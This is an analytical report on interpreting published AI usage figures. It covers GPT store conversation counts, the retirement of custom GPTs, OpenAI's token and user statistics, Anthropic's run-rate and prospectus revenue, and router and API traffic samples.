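The number of GPTs a builder published was a poor predictor of how much people used them. One builder, aikitcentral.com, had 9,401 GPTs with 42,344 conversations in total, an average of fewer than five each. Another, gptonline.ai, had 26 GPTs with more than 48 million conversations. The five most-used builders' 139 GPTs had 115 million conversations, equal to about 27% of all those the study counted in the store's eight categories, including "Other".

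That total of about 424 million conversations was small compared with ChatGPT's overall use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in December 2024 that users were sending ChatGPT about a billion messages a day. Even at ten messages per conversation, all the categorised GPTs together would have handled just over four days' worth of that traffic in more than a year.

These figures are approximate. The paper describes the counter loosely, so a "conversation" could mean a single question, and the store rounded any count above 100. The crawl also started from GPTs listed on an independent site or returned by OpenAI's search, so it probably missed some that had no users. If so, the true share with fewer than 100 conversations was higher than 90%. The data also omit private GPTs, a few of which may have been heavily used, such as one that a large firm's support team opened every day.

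The number of new GPTs in the dataset peaked at 27,896 on 10 November 2023, in the week of the announcement. A smaller peak of 10,906 came the day after the store opened. So OpenAI published the 3 million figure during a period of intense curiosity, before the store had any record of use.

### What happened to the payments

At the launch, OpenAI promised a revenue programme in the first quarter of 2024, starting with builders in the United States and paying them according to how much people used their GPTs. A test started in March, according to *Openai custom gpt store available free subscribers*, a news report from that May. OpenAI does not appear to have expanded it into a general programme. Su and colleagues may have been misled about this, since they describe the store as sharing revenue with successful builders but also recommend that the platform introduce rewards based on performance.

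The store's audience was also limited, because only paying subscribers could use it until OpenAI opened it to free users in May 2024. In *Did everyone realize the users would have to be plus members?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one builder objected to making the "average Joe" pay for ChatGPT just to use someone else's GPT. Another user suggested paying the $20 a month. Builders who shared a GPT also gave OpenAI an irrevocable, royalty-free licence, according to terms quoted in a post in a second thread, *What happens to custom GPT the ones I made*.

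A general programme would have paid most builders very little. At a hypothetical one cent per conversation, nine in ten GPTs would have earned less than a dollar in total by January 2025, while gptonline.ai would have earned about $484,000. A minimum payout, which many such schemes have, would have excluded nearly all builders.

OpenAI's plan for apps relied on builders earning money from their own customers. In October 2025 it promised details on how builders could make money, including support for a standard that lets people buy things inside ChatGPT. By December, Bloomberg reported, apps could send users to the builder's website or phone app to buy physical goods, and OpenAI was exploring other options. This helps a furniture retailer much more than someone who wrote a popular study aid as a GPT and has nothing else to sell.

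### The retirement of custom GPTs

OpenAI stopped individuals from building new GPTs before it announced the end of the format. A note dated 18 August in the forum thread *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026) quotes a help centre statement that personal accounts, including paid ones, could no longer create or publish GPTs. Existing GPTs kept working.

The wider announcement came on 11 September, according to Digital Matters' *Custom GPT Retirement on December 11* (2026), a guide for charities and associations. OpenAI first planned to stop Enterprise customers from creating GPTs on 25 September, but postponed the change to 26 October, when it took effect for the affected workspaces. The general retirement is scheduled for 11 December 2026, when GPTs and their pages will become inaccessible.

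Workspaces with an approved deferral have longer, as do those that meet FedRAMP, the US government's security standard for cloud services. OpenAI's help pages have given the date for these workspaces as 11 February 2027, but *Retiro de GPT personalizados* (Blanco, 2026), posted on 2 December, gave it as 28 February. OpenAI may have moved this date too.

Separately, Blanco reports that GPT-5, o3 and four related models will stop accepting API requests on 11 December. He warns readers not to confuse the two shutdowns, since migrating a GPT will not fix a program that calls a retired model. A fall in OpenAI's usage in mid-December could come from either one.

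**What moves and what stays behind.** Suppose the furniture retailer has a public GPT that gives advice on sofas, with instructions, a care guide and returns policy as files, and an action that looks up orders. When the retailer's administrator migrates it, the instructions become a skill and the files become reference documents (França, 2026, *Por que a OpenAI desistiu dos GPTs personalizados*). Connected apps also move, but this GPT has none because OpenAI let a GPT use either apps or actions, but not both. Only the last published version transfers, so any draft changes are lost.

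The action does not transfer, so a developer has to rebuild the order lookup. Digital Matters interprets OpenAI's documentation as pointing to an MCP server for this. A company that joined in 2023 would by then have connected the same order system to ChatGPT three times, as a plugin, an action and an MCP server. The choice of model, past conversations and sharing settings do not transfer either. The old GPT becomes read-only and keeps working until its retirement date.

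The loss of public sharing is more awkward for small builders. A GPT could be open to anyone with the link, but the new plugin starts private, and OpenAI lists options for sharing it only within the workspace. To reach the public again, the retailer has to submit the plugin to the directory and pass review. Its customers can't migrate the GPT themselves, and OpenAI warns in its *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* that access to a public GPT does not guarantee access to its replacement. According to the FAQ, the timetable depends on the workspace where the GPT was made, so someone with a free account can lose access to a GPT because of a notice sent to a company they don't know.

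People with personal accounts have fewer tools for moving their GPTs. França reports that OpenAI advises them to recreate the GPTs as plugins or as Projects (ChatGPT folders that hold instructions and files). A Project may be enough for someone who was the only user of their GPT.

OpenAI says it is moving from GPTs to plugins because a plugin keeps a user's instructions together with the apps and information a task needs. The usage data suggest that low use may also have been a reason, since most public GPTs had almost no audience. OpenAI had also tried other successors. In April it launched workspace agents, which the blog post *Custom GPTs Are Dead* described as the official replacement and which were due to move to paid credits within two weeks. Anyone who rebuilt a GPT as a workspace agent that spring was then told about plugins in September.

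Builders had been through a similar change in 2023, when OpenAI introduced GPTs and Gizmodo quoted plugin developers who considered plugins the better product and hoped that OpenAI would keep them. This time the longest thread on the forum's page for GPT builders is about loss of access, and it grew from 44 replies on 16 October to 112 by 18 November. Another builder titled a post "One Month of Work Leading to a Dead End!" Others asked what would happen to their chat history or complained that the tool for creating plugins had no way to delete a file. The worries about access and chat history have some basis, because sharing settings and past conversations do not transfer. But forums attract people with problems, so these threads can't show what share of builders minded.

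Google's Gems may be heading the same way. *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*, a guide for communications teams from Comms With AI, lists March 2027 as the start of their retirement. Google has not confirmed the date, and teams that depend on Gems should treat it as a rumour until it does.

### Why a count of listings says little about use

A figure of about 4,000 apps circulated around DevDay 2026, though it is hard to trace to a published OpenAI document. There were 3 million GPTs, or 750 for every app, but most of that gap comes from what each number includes. The 3 million covered every GPT that any subscriber had saved, privately or publicly, while each app in the directory has a developer and has passed a review. Counting only the roughly 72,000 public GPTs with at least 100 conversations lowers the ratio to 18 to one, and even those GPTs had met a much lower standard than the apps.

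The count is an even weaker measure of how much people use the apps. A single app from a company such as Spotify could have more users than thousands of others combined, just as gptonline.ai's 26 GPTs attracted more than a thousand times as much use as aikitcentral.com's 9,401. Use can also fall while developers keep submitting apps that nobody opens, or rise while OpenAI removes inactive ones. Even more direct measures are hard to interpret because apps can be installed or used automatically. A useful report would state how many people used an app in a given month, how many came back the next month, and how many of them had chosen it themselves.

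The old GPT store showed a rough conversation count on every GPT's page, so researchers could tell busy GPTs from abandoned ones. Those pages will be removed on 11 December. For plugins, OpenAI lets workspace administrators export the public catalogue as a spreadsheet, from a snapshot that may be up to 48 hours old. OpenAI says the export includes plugin, app and skill details, developers, versions, dates added and verification status, but does not mention installations or conversations.

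## Reading the figures that providers publish

Like counts of listings, the larger totals that providers publish for developers, tokens and revenue can mislead readers who don't know what went into them. For example, three articles in the autumn of 2026 gave different figures for Anthropic's revenue. In mid-October, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) reported $16.8 billion. Less than two weeks later, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reported $16.3 billion, and a week after that, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported $17 billion. The $16.3 billion covered the six months to June, while the other two figures were earlier and later versions of the total for July to September, so the differences don't reflect a dip and recovery in sales.

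Five questions catch most errors of this kind:

1. What does the number count? A "user" may be a person or an account, a "developer" may be anyone who has ever created an API key, and a token may be new input, cached input or output.
2. What period does it cover? A rate per minute, a month's total and a yearly projection can all describe the same activity.
3. Does it count only those who were active in that period, or everyone who has ever taken part? A cumulative count can't fall, even if most people leave.
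4. Which routes does it include? A provider's figure may cover its own API alone, or add its assistant, its search engine and sales through the cloud companies.
5. Who checked it? Auditors examine a company's annual accounts. No outsider checks a number in a keynote, although router volumes and the spending records of firms such as Ramp let outsiders test parts of it.

### OpenAI's developers, users and tokens

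Altman opened DevDay in October 2025 by comparing OpenAI with its position two years earlier. OpenAI (2025) published the 2025 figures on its event page. The table also includes the 1.2 billion weekly users that the company cited at DevDay 2026.

| Figure | Date | Active or cumulative | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million developers | 2023 | Active each week | Developers, not defined |
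| 4 million developers | October 2025 | Cumulative, no start date | Those who "have built with OpenAI" |
| About 300 million tokens a minute | 2023 | A rate | The API |
| 6 billion tokens a minute | October 2025 | A rate | "The API platform" |
| Over 800 million users | October 2025 | Active each week | ChatGPT |
| 1.2 billion users | September 2026 | Active each week | OpenAI's "collective" users |

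OpenAI's two developer counts can't be used to calculate growth because they measure different things. The 2 million figure from 2023 counts weekly developers, while the 4 million figure from October 2025 is cumulative. Someone who tried the API once in 2021 is included in the 4 million, but would not have been in the 2 million unless they were still using it in 2023. The cumulative figure would be correct whether OpenAI had 1 million or 3 million weekly developers in October 2025.

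Every developer active in a given week has built with OpenAI at some point, so there can't have been more than 4 million weekly developers in October 2025. If OpenAI meant the same thing by "developer" both times, the weekly number at most doubled.

The user counts are easier to compare over time because they are all weekly. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and 800 million by October 2025. The 2026 figure is about 50% higher, but the word "collective" may mean that it includes people who use other OpenAI products, such as Codex. If so, ChatGPT alone grew by less.

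Published reports disagree about how many tokens OpenAI's API processes per minute. Coconote, a note-taking site, has an automatic transcript of the 2025 keynote in which Altman gives about 300 million for 2023, while Willison's (2025) *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* gives 200 million. For 2025, both sources give 6 billion, which OpenAI's own page confirms, while Constellation Research's *OpenAI sets SDKs for app integrations, agentic AI building blocks* gives 8 billion. The 2023 figure is less certain. A transcript made from the recording would normally be more reliable than live notes, but this one also says "more than 800 people" use ChatGPT every week, omitting the word "million". The API's token traffic therefore grew either 20-fold or 30-fold in 23 months, doubling about every five months.

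Rates per minute are hard to picture, and other companies publish monthly totals. The conversion is simple:

6 billion × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 30 days = 259.2 trillion tokens

This assumes that 6 billion was an average. If OpenAI was quoting a busy minute with twice the average traffic, the month's total would be about 130 trillion. OpenAI did not say which it meant or how many of the tokens were cached input. The figure for "the API platform" presumably excludes ChatGPT conversations, and probably also OpenAI models that Microsoft runs for its own cloud customers.

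Google's figures show how much a total depends on which routes it counts. In October 2025 Google reported that it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products, five times OpenAI's 259 trillion. But Google's total included text that its models read and wrote inside services such as Search, so it counted AI-written summaries shown to people who typed an ordinary search and had not chosen to use Gemini. Google reported separately that customers were using about 7 billion tokens a minute through its API, close to OpenAI's 6 billion. That is roughly 302 trillion tokens in 30 days, so more than three-quarters of Google's larger total did not come from customers using the API directly.

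### Users, requests and tokens per request

A token total is the product of three numbers:

tokens = users × requests per user × tokens per request

Total tokens processed equal the number of users times requests per user times tokens per request, so growth in each multiplies. If users double, requests per user rise fivefold and each request becomes twice as long, the total rises 20-fold. An outsider who sees only the total can't distinguish this from a 20-fold rise in users alone.

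Coding agents raise the second and third numbers. Suppose a software firm has 100 engineers who each ask a chat assistant 20 questions a day, at 1,500 tokens a question, for a total of 3 million tokens a day. The firm then gives the engineers a coding agent. Each engineer sets it five tasks a day, and the agent calls the model 50 times per task. The first call sends 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each later call resends the history with about 2,000 more tokens of results and replies.

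If *b* is the size of the first call, *k* the amount added at each step and *n* the number of calls, the input for one task is:

*nb* + *k* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

Fifty calls use 500,000 + 2,450,000, or 2.95 million tokens. The 100 engineers now use about 1.5 billion input tokens a day, almost 500 times as many as before. The number of users has not changed, and each engineer types fewer requests than with the chat assistant, but daily calls per engineer have risen from 20 to 250 and the average call has grown from 1,500 tokens to 59,000.

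Longer tasks raise the total even faster because of the squared term. If a task takes 100 calls instead of 50, its input rises from 2.95 million tokens to 10.9 million. Real agents compress their history as it grows, so the increase is usually smaller.

The bill rises much more slowly than the token count. Only 108,000 of the 2.95 million tokens are new text, and the provider can cache the rest. At GPT-6.1 Sol's prices, the task's input would cost $5.90 without caching and about $0.50 with it, ignoring the small charge for writing to the cache. A provider that reports tokens will therefore show far more growth from agents than one that reports revenue.

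A few people can also account for a lot of tokens. In Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user*, Altman says that the heaviest user at OpenAI uses about 100 billion tokens a month, and that OpenAI has found someone elsewhere who uses more. He puts the equivalent figure six years earlier at about 100,000. At the 2026 rate, about 2,600 such users would match the whole API platform's token volume in October 2025. Axios also reports that some companies rank their employees by token use. Such a ranking gives employees a reason to run agents whether or not the work needs them.

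If OpenAI's number of weekly developers at most doubled from 2023 to 2025 while tokens rose at least 20-fold, the average active developer accounted for at least ten times as many tokens. Agents are one likely reason. Another is that a developer's app may have gained customers, whose traffic all goes through the developer's single account. The published figures can't separate these two explanations, which would support very different conclusions about how many people AI reaches.

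### GPT-4o and 0.1% of users

Percentages can make a large number look small. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT. One reason it gave was that "only 0.1% of users" still chose the model each day. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o once before and restored it after some Plus and Pro subscribers said that they needed more time and preferred its warmth.

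If the 0.1% was a share of the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI had reported in October, it comes to 800,000 people, about the population of San Francisco. OpenAI did not state the denominator, and the answer depends on it:

| What "users" might mean | Size of the group | 0.1% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who uses ChatGPT in a week | 800 million | 800,000 |
| Everyone who uses it in a day (hypothetical) | 400 million | 400,000 |
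| Paying subscribers only (hypothetical) | 40 million | 40,000 |

The choice of denominator can also hide how popular the model was among the people who could use it. If 800,000 people chose GPT-4o on a typical day and ChatGPT offered it only to the 40 million paying subscribers in the table, its share among those subscribers would be 2%, twenty times the published figure.

The figure is also daily, so it covers everyone who used GPT-4o only if the same people chose it every day. If most of them opened it once a week, for a particular kind of writing, the number of people who lost something they used could be several times larger. The figure excludes apps that called GPT-4o through the API, where OpenAI made no changes at the time.

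OpenAI may still have been right to retire the model, since by its account most use had already moved to GPT-5.2. A company deciding which models to keep running may reasonably look at each model's share of use, because it has to weigh the cost of serving a model against its traffic. But 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is still a lot of people, so someone studying how people depend on a particular model needs to know the number of users.

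### Run rate and recognised revenue

Revenue has an advantage over tokens as a measure of use because it counts only what customers pay for. Companies mainly report it as recognised revenue or as a run rate. Recognised revenue is what a company has earned, under accounting rules, from services it delivered in a stated period. A run rate scales revenue from a short recent period up to a full year.

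Anthropic has published both, because it had to file accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. It filed its prospectus, known as an S-1, on 26 October 2026. According to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, an amendment of 10 November put the run rate at about $81 billion on 31 October. Anthropic calculates it like this:

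run rate = 13 × usage fees over the last 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription fees

Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, almost a year. Each period contains four of every weekday, so a month with an extra weekend doesn't distort the result. For example, suppose usage fees are $5.5 billion over 28 days and subscriptions are $0.8 billion a month. Multiplying the fees by 13 and the subscriptions by 12 would give $71.5 billion plus $9.6 billion, or $81.1 billion a year.

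The multiplication also magnifies anything unusual in the window. A customer that spent $100 million on a one-off project in October would add $1.3 billion to the run rate, although Anthropic would receive only $100 million. Anthropic warns investors that holidays can move the figure, that nobody has independently verified it, and that it can include money from customers the company later finds to have broken its rules.

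The figures show how far a run rate can exceed recognised revenue. Rijo lists recognised revenue for 2025 and the first two quarters of 2026, and Ehsan gives it for the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. Subtraction gives the figure for the last quarter of 2025.

| Quarter | Recognised revenue | Change on previous quarter | Quarter × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.382 billion | | $5.5 billion |
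| October–December 2025 | $2.040 billion | +48% | $8.2 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $4.731 billion | +132% | $18.9 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.555 billion | +144% | $46.2 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $16.956 billion | +47% | $67.8 billion |

Anthropic recognised about $35.3 billion in revenue in the twelve months to September 2026. Its run rate a month later was about $81 billion, 2.3 times as much. Saying that Anthropic makes $81 billion a year would therefore overstate its revenue for the past year, and would be a forecast if applied to the next one. Anthropic says that the run rate is not a forecast and that its growth will slow, perhaps sharply.

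A run rate can also turn out too low. Four times the first quarter of 2026 is $18.9 billion, but Anthropic recognised $28.5 billion in the following six months. When a company is growing this fast, the length and end date of the window affect the result most. The $81 billion is higher than the third quarter's annualised $67.8 billion mainly because it describes October, after further growth. Ehsan estimates that the run rate was about $71 billion on 30 September, which implies a rise of about 14% in October. Three months at that pace would add 48%, almost the same as the growth from the second quarter to the third.

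The choice of comparison period also affects how fast growth appears. Third-quarter revenue was up 1,127% on a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). It was up 47% on the previous quarter, when growth had been 144%, which is why Nolan could accurately report a slowdown on the same day. The yearly rate mostly reflects growth in the spring.

The prospectus of 26 October left out full third-quarter results, and some readers accused Anthropic of hiding them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought it more likely that 26 days was too short to prepare statements to the required standard. He expected them in the next amendment, and Anthropic included them on 2 November. The final figure was $16.956 billion, compared with the $16.8 billion reported in October, so the early figure understated the quarter's growth by a point or two.

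The accounts in a prospectus are checked more than figures announced in a keynote, but not all of them equally strictly. US rules require an auditor to examine the annual figures, while recent quarters can appear unaudited. The SEC reviews the document but does not vouch for it, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the contents. Still, a company that misstates its revenue in a prospectus can face lawsuits from investors, which gives these figures more weight than most in this field.

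Profit and loss figures from the same filing attracted as much attention, but they don't show how much customers used Claude. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion. Of that, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge, recorded because notes and other agreements that convert into shares had become more valuable as the company did. Its operating loss, which excludes that charge, was $693 million.

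Anthropic has since listed on the Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That money came from investors, and it is close to the $81 billion run rate only by coincidence.

### Sales through the clouds, gross and net

When the furniture retailer pays AWS for Claude, AWS keeps part of the money. Anthropic can report the whole payment as revenue and AWS's share as an expense, which is gross reporting, or it can report only what it receives, which is net reporting. Gross reporting gives a higher revenue figure for the same use of Claude.

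Anthropic reports revenue gross, before subtracting what its distributors receive. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, an article by 龙, relays Reuters' account of a draft prospectus. In 2025, about $2.16 billion of Anthropic's sales, or 47% of the total, went through Amazon and Google. Reuters estimated that the two companies received about $351 million for distributing them, or 16 cents of each dollar. Anthropic recorded that amount under sales, marketing and partnerships.

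| 2025 | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Sales through Amazon and Google | $2.16 billion | $1.81 billion |
| All other sales | $2.43 billion | $2.43 billion |
| Total revenue | $4.59 billion | $4.23 billion |

Reporting revenue net of the cloud providers' share would have lowered Anthropic's 2025 figure by about 8%. Reuters reported in June that OpenAI had told investors and staff the gross method inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. That objection looks exaggerated for 2025 but more plausible for 2026. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, and 48% of it came through cloud providers, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). If the providers still took 16 cents per dollar, their share was about $2.6 billion.

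Anthropic says it follows accounting rules, which depend on whether a company is the principal in a sale, meaning it controls the service before the customer gets it, or an agent that arranges the sale for someone else. Anthropic says it is the principal because it sets the price and is responsible for the service. That is easy to accept for Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic runs itself, but less obvious for Bedrock, where AWS runs the model. Anthropic's treatment may well be correct, but a reader may still need to adjust its total before comparing it with that of a company that reports net.

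Cloud platforms' share of Anthropic's sales grew from 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. Some of that growth may be new demand, and some may be existing customers who moved their spending to a cloud bill. Revenue figures alone don't distinguish the two.

Anthropic also buys computing power from the companies that sell its models. AWS revenue rose 39% in the third quarter, to $46 billion, and Amazon does not state how much came from Anthropic. Treating Anthropic's revenue and AWS's growth as separate signs of demand for AI therefore counts some of the same activity twice. Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic, and Ehsan points out that some of their investment returns to them as cloud spending.

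### Customers, concentration and retention

Most of Anthropic's revenue depends directly on how many tokens its customers use. In 2025 it earned about $3.8 billion from usage and $789 million from subscriptions, according to *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 金融界. Usage therefore brought in 83% of revenue, and Anthropic expects it to remain the vast majority. Subscribers are likely a much larger share of Claude users than of revenue, so revenue is a poor guide to the number of users.

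Anthropic reports customers by how much they spend. More than 11,900 were paying at least $100,000 a year by the third quarter of 2026, up from more than 950 a year earlier. Nearly 2,000 were paying $1 million or more, and 250 were paying $10 million or more, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026).

The number of customers above a spending threshold rises both when new customers arrive and when existing ones spend more. A firm that paid $90,000 in 2025 and $110,000 in 2026 adds one to the count, although it was already a customer. Such counts are also a poor guide to revenue. If every customer paid only the minimum for its tier, the 11,900 would bring in about $5.2 billion a year, a small part of the $35.3 billion that Anthropic recognised in twelve months. Much of the rest came from customers far above the thresholds.

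Five customers accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or around $8.3 billion. No customer exceeded 10%, whereas the two largest had 12% each in 2025, so Anthropic became less dependent on its biggest customers by share. In dollars, however, the biggest accounts grew much larger. The two largest customers in 2025 each paid about $550 million over the full year, while the largest in 2026 must have paid at least $1.7 billion in nine months, since that was the average for the five.

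Almost half of Anthropic's sales pass through a few cloud companies, and at least one of them would almost certainly exceed 10% if Anthropic treated it as the customer. The filing's 10% figure must therefore be based on the firms that buy through them. Anthropic doesn't name its largest customers, so readers can't tell how many people use Claude through each one. A company that builds a coding tool on Claude may have hundreds of thousands of users, while a bank's account may serve only the bank.

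Fried reports that about half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, which suggests wide adoption among big firms. Fried also reports that those customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter. The first figure measures how many large firms have begun to buy, and the second how much their business depends on Anthropic. An investor would see room for growth in the gap between them, but the second figure is more useful to a policy analyst asking how far AI has changed large companies.

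Between 5% and 7% of Anthropic's revenue over the nine months, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. Some outside experts think that much of this was distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of requests and trains another model on the answers. If they are right, part of Anthropic's measured demand came from rivals copying its product, and it would disappear if Anthropic got better at stopping them.

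The number of customers doesn't show whether they will stay. Most of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time. Tomasz Tunguz of the investment firm Theory Ventures listed the fact that customers aren't guaranteed to stay among the arguments against a very high valuation, since Anthropic's own computing commitments run for years.

Companies that sell software usually answer this question with net revenue retention. They take the customers they had a year ago, add up what those same customers pay now, and divide by what they paid then:

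net revenue retention = this year's revenue from last year's customers ÷ last year's revenue from them

Net retention can look excellent even when a provider has lost many of its customers. Suppose a provider had 100 customers paying $1 million each. A year later, 30 have left, 69 pay the same as before, and one now uses coding agents across the company and pays $51 million. Revenue from the original 100 customers has risen from $100 million to $120 million, so net retention is 120%.

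Gross revenue retention is stricter because it excludes increases in customers' spending. In the example it is 70%, since the provider kept $70 million of the original $100 million. The two measures differ more under usage billing than for software with a fixed fee per employee, because one customer's bill can rise fiftyfold without a new contract. A bill can also fall even if the customer hasn't lost interest, for example after a price cut or a switch to a cheaper model from the same provider. To judge loyalty, an outsider would need both retention figures, the number of customers who left, and the change in prices over the same year.

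## What samples of real traffic show

Token totals, revenue and customer counts measure how much people use a model, but not what they use it for. The companies that handle the requests can best find that out, and three have published studies. OpenRouter covers traffic to hundreds of models from many makers, Anthropic covers Claude, and OpenAI covers ChatGPT and Codex. Their results differ widely. For example, programming made up more than half of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025, while help with coding, maths and data made up less than 5% of messages from personal ChatGPT accounts in September 2026.

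### OpenRouter's 100 trillion tokens

Aubakirova and colleagues analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens, from billions of requests over about two years. Most of their results cover the 13 months to November 2025. Each record includes the model, the time, the token counts and whether the model called a tool, but the researchers did not see any prompts or replies.

The researchers identified the subjects of requests using labels that OpenRouter attaches to a random sample of about 0.25% of prompts. OpenRouter sends up to the first 1,000 characters of each sampled prompt to a Google service that sorts text by topic, and it discards low-confidence labels. The researchers grouped the remaining labels into categories such as programming, roleplay, translation and education. They excluded "Others", the category for prompts that fit nowhere else, from most of their analyses, so a category's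 share is usually its share of the traffic that had a clear label.

A thousand-character sample of a request may not include the user's question. The furniture retailer's support assistant opens every request with 4,000 tokens (roughly 16,000 characters) of instructions and returns policy. If the classifier starts at the top, it receives a sixteenth of that text and none of the customer's message. It would probably give the same label to a complaint about a broken sofa leg and a request for a poem. In such cases the label is evidence of what the app is for, and only indirectly of what the user wanted.

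According to the paper, OpenRouter classifies prompts only from customers who agree to it in exchange for a discount. The sample would over-represent developers who care about price and leave out firms with confidential material.

**Open-weight and closed models.** Open-weight models grew to a third of OpenRouter's tokens, and much of that growth came from Chinese models, whose weekly share rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Over the year, Chinese open-weight models averaged 13.0% of tokens, other open-weight models 13.7%, and closed models from outside China 70%. DeepSeek's models processed 14.4 trillion tokens, more than those of Qwen, Meta and Mistral combined, but DeepSeek's lead shrank. Two of its models accounted for over half of open-weight tokens at the start of the period, and by the end no single model had more than a quarter.

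Aubakirova and colleagues found that open-weight models kept their gains for weeks after each release, and they take this as a sign of real production use. Much of that use may not be what "production" brings to mind, since about 52% of open-weight tokens were labelled as roleplay, in which a model plays a character in a story, game or chat. Another 15–20% went to programming. They think roleplayers like open-weight models partly because they have fewer content filters. In the paper, roleplay includes sexual content, but the version on OpenRouter's website lists adult content as a separate category. Chinese open-weight models had a more technical mix, with 39% for programming and technology and 33% for roleplay.

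Across all models, programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% by November. The starting figure is doubtful because, according to the study, consistent labels began only in May 2025. The later figure overstates the share of requests that were about code, since programming prompts were three to four times as long as others. If programming used half of all tokens, it made up 20% of requests at four times the length, or 25% at three times.

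The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000, while the average reply grew from about 150 to 400. Models built for step-by-step reasoning went from almost no traffic in early 2025 to more than half of all tokens, and the share of tokens from requests in which the model called a tool also rose. Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that the median request is now part of an agent-like loop, but their averages don't establish that. Programming prompts are a fifth of requests and four times as long as other prompts, so an overall average of 6,000 tokens implies an average of about 15,000 for programming and 3,750 for the other four-fifths. Many of those other requests could be ordinary questions with a document attached. The evidence is much better for the claim that agents use a large share of tokens.

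More than half of OpenRouter's use came from outside the United States, and Asia's share of spending more than doubled over the study period. The study assigns each account to the country of its billing address, so if a furniture retailer pays from Singapore and sells in Germany, all its traffic counts as Singapore's.

To study loyalty, the researchers grouped users by when they first used a model and tracked how many came back in later months. A few early groups stayed far longer than the groups that followed. The researchers call this the "Glass Slipper" effect, after Cinderella. They argue that a new model is sometimes the first to meet a need certain users already had, and that those users then stay. But people who try a model in its first weeks may also differ from later arrivals. For instance, more of them may be professional developers building a product. The researchers also count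 users who move to the provider's own API as lost, even though those users still use the same model.

The study found only a weak link between a model's price and how much people used it, after allowing for cached input. This compares different models, and better models tend to cost more and attract users with their quality, which can hide a preference for lower prices among equally good models. Measuring that preference requires tracking how usage responds when one model's price changes, as economists have tried to do with router data.

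OpenRouter also publishes rankings of models by tokens, which journalists often cite as a league table. The order can change within weeks. Among reasoning models, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 led in the study's latest data, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had led a few weeks before. Because xAI gave its coding model away for a time, Aubakirova and colleagues left the company out of their comparison of providers' programming traffic. A ranking by tokens can put a free model that a few people run all day above a paid one with many more customers.

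### How much traffic a router covers

OpenRouter handled roughly a trillion tokens a day in late 2025. The study's average was much lower, about 0.14 trillion a day (100 trillion tokens over two years), because traffic grew quickly and most of it came near the end of that period. At the per-minute rates OpenAI and Google reported in October 2025, their APIs handled 8.64 trillion and 10.08 trillion tokens a day.

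| Traffic in late 2025 | Tokens a day | OpenRouter's volume as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | 8.64 trillion | 12% |
| OpenAI's and Google's APIs | 18.7 trillion | 5% |
| All of Google's products | About 43 trillion | 2% |

OpenRouter therefore carried at most about 5% of API traffic. The true share was smaller, because the 18.7 trillion leaves out Anthropic's API, models that AWS and Microsoft run for their customers, and private servers.

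The labelled sample is smaller still. If the sampled prompts were of average length, it covers 0.25% of a trillion tokens a day, or 2.5 billion, which OpenAI's API processed in 25 seconds. The main problem, though, is that OpenRouter's customers are not a random sample. A pollster can learn a lot about a country from a thousand people chosen at random, but developers choose whether to use OpenRouter. Those who want to compare twenty models or use cheap open-weight ones have good reason to use a router, while a bank with a contract for one provider's models has little reason to. Collecting more data from OpenRouter would not correct for this.

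OpenRouter's open-weight share may be very different from the share across the whole market. Open-weight models handled a third of OpenRouter's trillion tokens, or 0.33 trillion. If OpenAI's and Google's own APIs carried no open-weight traffic, that would be less than 2% of the three companies' combined tokens. The share across the whole market must be higher than that, because the calculation leaves out private servers and other hosts. Aubakirova and colleagues similarly note that small models' share on OpenRouter fell, but people run these models on their own machines more than any others, so their total use may have grown.

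### Claude through Anthropic's own API

Since early 2025, Anthropic has published its Economic Index, a series of studies of how Claude is used. The samples come from Claude.ai, the consumer product, and from Anthropic's own API. Claude itself classifies the anonymised transcripts by answering set questions about them and matching each one to a task in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and the work each involves.

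The API sample is the closest thing to a public record of how businesses build with a frontier model. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical tasks made up 46% of API records in November 2025, compared with 34% of Claude.ai conversations. Fixing software errors was the most common task on both and accounted for one in ten API records. Office and administrative work, such as handling email and processing documents, had grown three percentage points since August, to 13% of API records.

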